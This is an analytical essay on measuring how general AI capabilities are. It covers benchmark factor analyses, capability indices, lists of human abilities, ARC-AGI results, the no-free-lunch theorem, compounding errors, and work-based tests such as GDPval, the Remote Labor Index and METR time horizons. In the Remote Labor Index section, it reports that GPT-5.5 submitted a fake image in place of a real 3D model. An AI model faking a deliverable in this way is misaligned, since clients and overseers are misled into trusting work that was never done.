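| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests from 2023 or later, out of a set of 39 | About 50% by the first component |

Krakauer's five tests are all more or less written exams, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science. The forecasters' claim is about functions as different as seeing and bargaining, so Epoch AI's lower figure is probably more relevant, even though its analysts had to estimate many missing scores.

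### A single score for capability

Epoch AI also publishes the common factor as a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers seldom run every model on every test, so the index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *s* for each test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score about 73%. Fitting all the results together lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they took. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another, and a highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent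 in its own field.

Models that score well on one of the index's tests tend to score well on the others. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index would include seven more tests. The index has separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, because a model can score several points higher in one of these areas than it does overall.

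An index always produces one number, whether or not a single ability lies behind it. A decathlon's points total, for example, is a fair way to pick a winner, but it isn't evidence that running and throwing are the same skill.

### Is the common factor only a measure of scale?

A common factor across AI models might reflect scale or investment rather than a general ability inside any one model. Larger and newer models have had more computing power, data and money spent on them, and they do better at nearly everything. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Shared training data could also produce a common factor, since most developers draw on much the same internet text.

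Statisticians can check this by removing the effect of size. If two tests have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *z* with model size, what remains is:

correlation with size removed = (*r* − *z*²) ÷ (1 − *z*²)

If two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.9 with model size, the correlation between them after controlling for size is about −0.05, so size explains the whole relationship. If each test instead has a correlation of 0.6 with size, the remaining correlation is 0.69, and most of the relationship is still unexplained.

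The published figures fall between these cases. Within a single family of models, trained the same way at different sizes, Ruan and colleagues found that training compute accounts for over 90% of the variation in the first component. Size matters less across families. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability, with most of the gain in ability coming below about 10 billion parameters. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

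*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) has the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle. Removing the effect of model size reduced the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared, but Kearns concludes that this factor is best explained as a stand-in for scale. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which lets model size influence each ability and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

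But the dominant factor seems to have broken up because Kearns changed the assumed shape of the relationship, not because the analysis included size. A version with the S-shaped relationship and no information about size produced three main factors with almost the same shares as before (41%, 37% and 14%, against 41%, 36% and 14%). The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size, and it suggests that size explains part of the common factor but leaves a good deal of it unexplained.

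Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and one developer may have spent far more on the later stages of training. Spending could therefore still explain whatever remains after controlling for parameter count.

A cleaner test would be to train dozens of models with the same number of parameters, amount of data and computing power, varying only the training method or the mix of material, and then measure very different abilities, such as perception and bargaining. If there is a general ability, the models that plan best should also tend to see and converse best. If the common factor only measured scale, the correlations between abilities should disappear, or turn negative where learning one skill leaves less training time for another.

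Nobody seems to have run this experiment across all four functions. Khandelwal and colleagues came closest with controlled training runs, in which they found both positive transfer and interference between kinds of data.

Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for all of them. Test results would look much the same in both worlds.

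The second component in Epoch AI's data is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the reverse pattern. The top five models on it were all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. However, the component is only borderline significant, and those models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world.

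AI could come to perform every cognitive function whether models have one general ability or many separate skills. If the skills are separate, though, somebody has to pay for each one. In Epoch AI's words, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Developers will pay for coding, which has millions of customers. They have less reason to pay for a piano tuner's judgement, which would not emerge as a by-product of other skills if each had to be developed separately.

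### Scoring AI against a list of human abilities

Factor analysis compares AI models only with each other. To measure how much of the range of human mental abilities AI covers, several groups have scored it on each ability in a list.

The best known is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

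| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The gains are very uneven. GPT-5 scored 7 points more than GPT-4 for reasoning and 6 more for mathematics, but no more for storage, retrieval or speed. The factor analyses mostly don't test the abilities that failed to improve, which may be one reason they find that scores on all abilities rise together. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models are much better at visual tasks.

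*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's total of 57 includes a zero for storing new long-term memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would make the total zero. That seems too harsh, since a model can write notes to a file and read them back. How much a gap matters depends on whether a simple tool can fill it, and neither formula accounts for that.

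The OECD's list is broader because two of its nine indicators, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical skills. The other seven are language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; and critical thinking and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes five levels for each indicator, from problems that AI has already solved to full human equivalence. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs reliably, and experts judge the level where no good test exists. Level 5 on all nine indicators could indicate AGI.

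The OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* gives the example of GPT-4o, at level 3 for language. These ratings date from November 2024, so they are badly out of date. The OECD wrote that they needed updating and promised to do so in early 2026. A 2026 OECD working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, applies the indicators to occupations and finds that current AI comes closest to meeting the demands of routine information processing and administrative work.

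The OECD rates the state of the art across all kinds of AI, from language models to robots, so the ratings on different scales may come from different systems. Even level 5 on every scale would not establish the forecasters' claim about a single system combining the abilities.

Google DeepMind published a third list in March 2026, in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). It has ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Planning comes under executive functions. The paper proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then showing where each system falls within the range of human scores.

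That comparison is more demanding than a points total, but it included no model scores because many of the tests did not exist yet. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas where Burnell and Kelly thought the gap in testing was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Planning and dealing with other people, two of the functions the forecasters emphasise, are therefore among the hardest on this list to score.

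### Is a human list the right yardstick?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a fixed list keeps developers from claiming success on a favourable subset, since psychologists settled the ten domains in advance. The same paper notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions within them, which the ten-domain score does not require.

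Lists of human abilities also suit questions about work, because a machine needs most of the abilities a job requires before it can take over the whole job. The ten domains leave out too much for that purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares them with a fuller list of 16 human abilities and finds that Hendrycks and co-authors dropped six, including smell, touch and physical coordination, all of which a plumber uses.

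The list may not divide AI's abilities in the right places. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll categories describe how people differ from one another, and Ilić and Gignac looked for four of them in language models but did not find them. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. A single scale of difficulty can't rank tasks correctly for both people and AI, because the order can reverse. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

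*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the more fundamental objection that human abilities are themselves specialised, so matching them would not make a machine general. A list of human abilities also leaves out work that no person could do, such as comparing, in one afternoon, every contract a company has ever signed. Such a list is also a poor guide to how widely a technology is used, since electricity would score zero on nearly everything in all three lists.

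The equal weights are also hard to defend when assessing a technology. Giving each domain ten points is reasonable if the aim is to describe a mind, but an employer would weight the domains by how much of the work depends on them, so the weights would vary between workplaces. A translation agency could use a model that scored zero for visual processing, but a firm that inspects roofs from photographs could not.

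## Are AI's capabilities still narrow?

Most critics who still call AI narrow accept that current models can do a great deal. Some argue that AI gets its skills from practice on similar tasks and would struggle with anything new. Others argue that no mind or machine is general, so we should expect specialised systems to outperform broader ones. A more practical objection is that AI lacks abilities that many jobs need, such as learning on the job and working with one's hands.

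### Buying skill with training data

When someone plays chess well, it is fair to infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it using an ability that would also let them learn many other things. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that the same inference fails for a chess program. Its developers may have written chess knowledge into it, or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough of either, developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a single task.

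Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weightings, the formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is high when new situations differ a lot from those the system has practised on. Suppose two programs start with no useful knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. By this formula, the first is a thousand times more intelligent, even though they are equally skilled. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, because the full definition measures each term by the length of the shortest suitable computer program, and there is no general method for finding that length. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests.

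### The ARC tests

Chollet's own test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every row contains a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. Solving the puzzles takes no language or specialist knowledge, and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

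ARC-AGI has had three versions. The human times and launch scores below come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for the first version, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results for the other two.

| Version | Task | Time people need | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
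| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules or steps | About 5 minutes | 24% for the 2025 contest winner | 91.25% for the 2026 contest winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a game with no instructions | A few minutes for most games | 0.5% or less at launch | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with added memory |

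The foundation suspects that developers raised their scores on the first two versions partly by training models on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

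The third version is harder to buy. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The private games used for scoring differ deliberately from the public ones. Each level is scored by comparing the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that relies on blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually succeeds.

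The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A typical person would therefore fail some of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among only the players who completed it.

AI's progress on ARC-AGI-3 was sudden. Two months after its launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

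The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had already found that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with humans. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard one, but now publishes scores from both.

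With the extra memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### What the rising scores show

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of adaptability than a high score on the earlier versions, because the model has to discover each game's rules by playing. The score doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games of its own, but the model would still have had to work out the unfamiliar rules of the private games.

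High scores on the public games are much easier to achieve. The foundation's paper includes a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also describes custom software that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another game.

A model may also solve a puzzle with a poor grasp of its rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and on five further uses of each puzzle's rule. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. They solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five 1% to 8% of the time.

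Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues also did not give the five tests to ordinary people. The models were all older than GPT-6, and most ran with little time to reason. More important, models often contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly, which a person who understood the rule would seldom do.

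How efficiently Astra learns also depends on when one starts counting its experience. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn a game, but it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Measured from the start of training, it is a very inefficient learner. But an employer who adopts the finished model doesn't have to repeat that training, so what matters is how much more experience it needs for a new task. On ARC-AGI-3, it now needs less than a person does. However, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. The benchmark's next version, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

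### Is anything truly general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the search for general intelligence is a mistake because people don't have it either. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since he loses to programs that aren't especially difficult to write.

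They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones whenever resources are limited. A generalist animal has traits that suit several environments but are ideal for none. Training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on that problem. They conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry call for different AI systems.

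The 2026 ARC contests tested this idea by requiring entries to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics card. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes an even cheaper specialist, a small model trained from scratch that solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

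Specialised systems are therefore good value when a task is fixed and the budget is small. But a general model has the best overall score on ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder's entry was built on another general model, Alibaba's Qwen. If adapting a general model is the quickest way to build a specialised system, the choice between the two is less stark.

#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their argument with the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching a finite set of options, each of which has one of a finite number of scores. Take any two methods that never check the same option twice. If every possible assignment of scores to options counts equally, both methods have the same chance of finding any given sequence of scores after the same number of checks. For methods *a* and *b*, and *m* checks:

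Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

Here *d* is a sequence of *m* scores, and the sum runs over every possible assignment *f*. On average across all these problems, all methods, including random search, find equally good scores.

A building with three flats, one above another, shows why. Any of them may be wet, and the manager has time to check two. Under both methods, the manager starts with the top flat. Under the "follow the water" method, the manager then checks the middle flat if the top one is wet and the ground-floor flat if it is dry. The "contrary" method reverses this second choice.

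| Top | Middle | Ground | Wet flats found by following the water | Wet flats found by the contrary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | Wet | 2 | 2 |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | 2 | 1 |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | 1 | 2 |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | 1 | 1 |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | 1 | 1 |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | 0 | 1 |
| Dry | Dry | Wet | 1 | 0 |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **8** |

The methods tie because a wet top flat gives no information about the flat below when all eight patterns count equally. In a real building, water runs downwards. If a wet top flat always means a wet middle flat, the third and fourth patterns can't happen. Following the water then finds 6 wet flats across the remaining patterns, and the contrary method finds 5.

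The theorem applies to specialized systems too. Averaged over all possible problems, AlphaFold would do no better than guessing. A method can do well only by fitting the structure of the problems it meets, and the problems people care about share a lot of structure. For example, objects stay where they are unless something moves them, and people describe most of their work in language. A system that has learned these regularities can be good at many tasks without violating the theorem.

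Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite budget, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow only if every task needed its own share, but learning one skill can help with many tasks, as reading English does with contracts, complaints and repair manuals.

#### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025 that general intelligence is different from universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis argues that the human brain is general in a weaker sense, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable.

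Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can do neither. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention let it deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about real brains, and Hassabis's test is also too easy. Turing showed that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can run any computable procedure, so a standard based on unlimited resources would count even a payroll machine as general. But nothing could meet their own standard, which makes it useless for comparing AI with electricity or a person. People may be able to do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but that has been enough to fill every job in the economy. An AI system that could do the same tasks would be narrow by this definition, yet it could still enter every kind of work.

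Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, since they say AI does not need to be general to be extremely useful. They would rather judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks, including tasks no human can do. This is close to Chollet's view, except that they see no reason to measure AI against people.

### Learning on the job

Most AI models stop changing when their developers release them. A good building manager learns over the years which tenants exaggerate and which plumbers are reliable, but such a model's weights stay the same however many complaints it handles.

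Developers can get around this by letting the model keep notes. Frieder's system tests its guesses about a game with short sequences of actions. It saves the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful programs in files, which it keeps when its working memory fills up. The games it is tested on don't change its weights. In another set-up that ARC Prize tested, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

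This is real learning, but over a short period. The games are separate, and most take a person only minutes. A job would require the model to keep useful lessons for months, drop outdated ones and find the right one when it is needed. Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. A supplier's closing time is easy to write down, but it is much harder to record how he sounds when he is about to break a promise.

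Storage seems to be a large part of the problem, since Astra scored 37 percentage points higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Better memory software may therefore close much of this gap without any change in how models learn.

### Robots and driverless cars

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined animal movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people move without noticing how hard it is, while chess and algebra are recent and feel difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues see the paradox as further evidence that human abilities are specialised.

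Language models are also held back by a lack of data on physical skills. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think, but hardly anyone has recorded physical details such as the forces in a plumber's fingers during a repair.

Machines do a lot of physical work, but AI in this area still looks much as office software did before foundation models, with a different system for each job. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, but most factory robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed for one production line. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but its taxis can't do other physical tasks, such as carrying luggage upstairs.

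Amodei expects this to protect manual workers only briefly, because powerful AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them, but he is forecasting machines that don't exist yet. The better reply to the objection is that the forecasters' argument is about mental abilities. A system without hands can't replace a plumber, but it may still be able to do the job of the building manager who books one.

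### How quickly do developers close the gaps?

Amodei doubts that any of these weaknesses will last. At each release, developers measure what the model does badly, and customers report further problems. Developers then collect tasks that test those weaknesses and train the next model on them. Early image generators, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought the flaw was inherent. Amodei says that developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within a few months.

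The ARC tests fit this claim increasingly well. AI systems took about five years to score above 75% on the first version. Contest entries took 21 months to pass 85% on the second. On the third, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months.

Other weaknesses have lasted much longer. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and no entrant got further than eight miles. Today's driverless taxis took more than two decades of work and still serve only certain cities. Progress can also be uneven within a single function. GPT-6 Astra traces lines in pictures far better than its predecessor but is still poor at counting.

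The difference seems to depend on how easily developers can have AI practise the skill and check the results. The foundation's paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also say in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI's reasoning is tied to its knowledge. A computer can easily generate and mark grid puzzles, but a self-driving car has to practise among pedestrians, and it can take years to find out whether a business strategy was wise. Amodei's "few months" is therefore a good estimate for skills that software can mark, but much too optimistic for many others.

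In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says developers can close the remaining gaps by paying to record people doing the work and training the next model on the recordings. The blogger calls AI "fully general" and argues that any new jobs it creates will go to AI as well. But developers can record only tasks that people already do, so people will have to do a new job at first, unless the model can learn it without recordings.

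In Chollet's terms, a system widened in this way is still a collection of "bought" skills, however many it has. That doesn't matter to an employer who needs only those skills. A firm that has processed the same kinds of insurance claims for twenty years can use a model trained on such claims, even if the model can't learn anything else. But a repair company that meets unfamiliar equipment every week needs a model that can work out what to do from a manual and a few attempts.

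Forecasters should care more about how quickly AI can learn new tasks, because new kinds of work keep appearing. The number of new tasks that people still do at any time is roughly the number that appear each year multiplied by the years it takes AI to learn one. If 100 new kinds of task appear each year and developers need six months to train AI for each, people will be doing about 50 of them. If it takes five years, they will be doing about 500. If a model could learn most of them in an afternoon, people would be doing hardly any.

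## Do the separate abilities add up to whole jobs?

A system that could learn any new task in an afternoon might still do a whole job badly, because most jobs consist of many linked tasks and a mistake in one can spoil the others. A system can therefore do well on tests of each ability and still rarely finish work that needs them all.

### How errors multiply

Suppose an AI system handles a burst pipe in five steps, from assessing the damage to settling the insurance claim. Each step requires perception, speech, planning and strategy, and the system performs each function correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, it gets a single step right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and all five steps right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all five steps right 90% of the time, it would have to perform each function correctly about 99.5% of the time.

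This assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If the system checks each step and tries once more when it finds a fault, its chance of getting the step right is:

chance with one retry = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *c* is the share of faults that the check catches. The results depend heavily on how good the check is:

| Checking | One step | Five steps |
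|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 36% |
| Catches half of all faults, one retry | 89% | 56% |
| Catches every fault, one retry | 97% | 84% |
| Catches every fault, two retries | 99% | 97% |

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Its results were mixed on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

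Checking work can be as hard as doing it. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes projects that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, ran with Claude Fable 5.2. AI systems acting as critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but they didn't catch when a project was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to judge that himself. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by trying again, such as wrongly telling the insurer that the leak began in March.

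### The weakest task

Economists make a similar argument about the value of work. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although almost everything else on board worked. Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory of production after the seal. In a simplified form:

value = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*V* is the value of the work if every task is done perfectly, and each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. Suppose a repair worth £1,000 involves four tasks. If AI does three of them at a quality of 0.95 and the fourth at 0.5, the result is worth £1,000 × 0.95³ × 0.5, or about £429. Raising the first three to 0.99 would add about £56. If the fourth were at 0.95, the same improvement would add about £107, so progress on the strong tasks adds less value while a weak one remains.

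In stricter *weak-link* models, doing some tasks well can hardly make up for doing another badly. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and a person needed the usual time for the other 10%, the AI and the person together could work at most ten times as fast. EconoTimes reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that fit this pattern. If AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where somebody still has to run the experiments.

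Coordination may be a weak link too. Alex Imas and co-authors, whose work EconoTimes also describes, distinguish AI's competence at individual tasks from its ability to coordinate work within a firm. They expect progress on tasks alone to change wages and prices gradually, without much effect on how industries are organised.

If AI does one task in a job badly, a firm can easily give that task to a person. The work then gets done well, but AI hasn't taken over the job. Testing AI on whole pieces of work is therefore a better check on the forecasters' argument than separate scores for the four abilities.

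### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare AI with professionals on office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The model receives a request and any reference files, and produces a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar file. Other professionals then compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which.

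In the first GDPval results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes article on the model's ARC scores, 2026), so the published scores don't cover the strongest models.

These are real professional tasks, but they are small and well defined, and someone has already decided what needs doing and collected the material. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the 220 public tasks take an expert a median of 2.34 hours and come with a median of one reference file. The paper also introduces 83 tasks, called GDPWorks, with a median of six files and four hours of expert time, which would be a better test of the ability to work out what matters.

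### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 larger projects that clients paid for, collected from freelancers on the Upwork platform. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and were worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

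The share of acceptable projects has risen quickly from a very low base:

| Date | Best system | Acceptable projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

In July, Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The comparison slightly favours Fable, which could spend up to $150 per project, while the others could spend up to $50. US export controls cut Fable's test short after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

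Part of the improvement may come from better checking. In the July tests, a second agent opened each file, compared it with the client's brief and sent faulty work back until the work passed or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. But the models had also improved, so the scores don't show how much the loop contributed.

When the Center tried AI reviewers in place of people, they overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. This is an example of the second row of the checking table, or something worse, because a check that misses faults also gives the client false confidence.

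### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

*t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its *50% time horizon*. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person takes, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

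In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

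The exact lengths deserve less trust than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the version of the test it introduced in January (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3.

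Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

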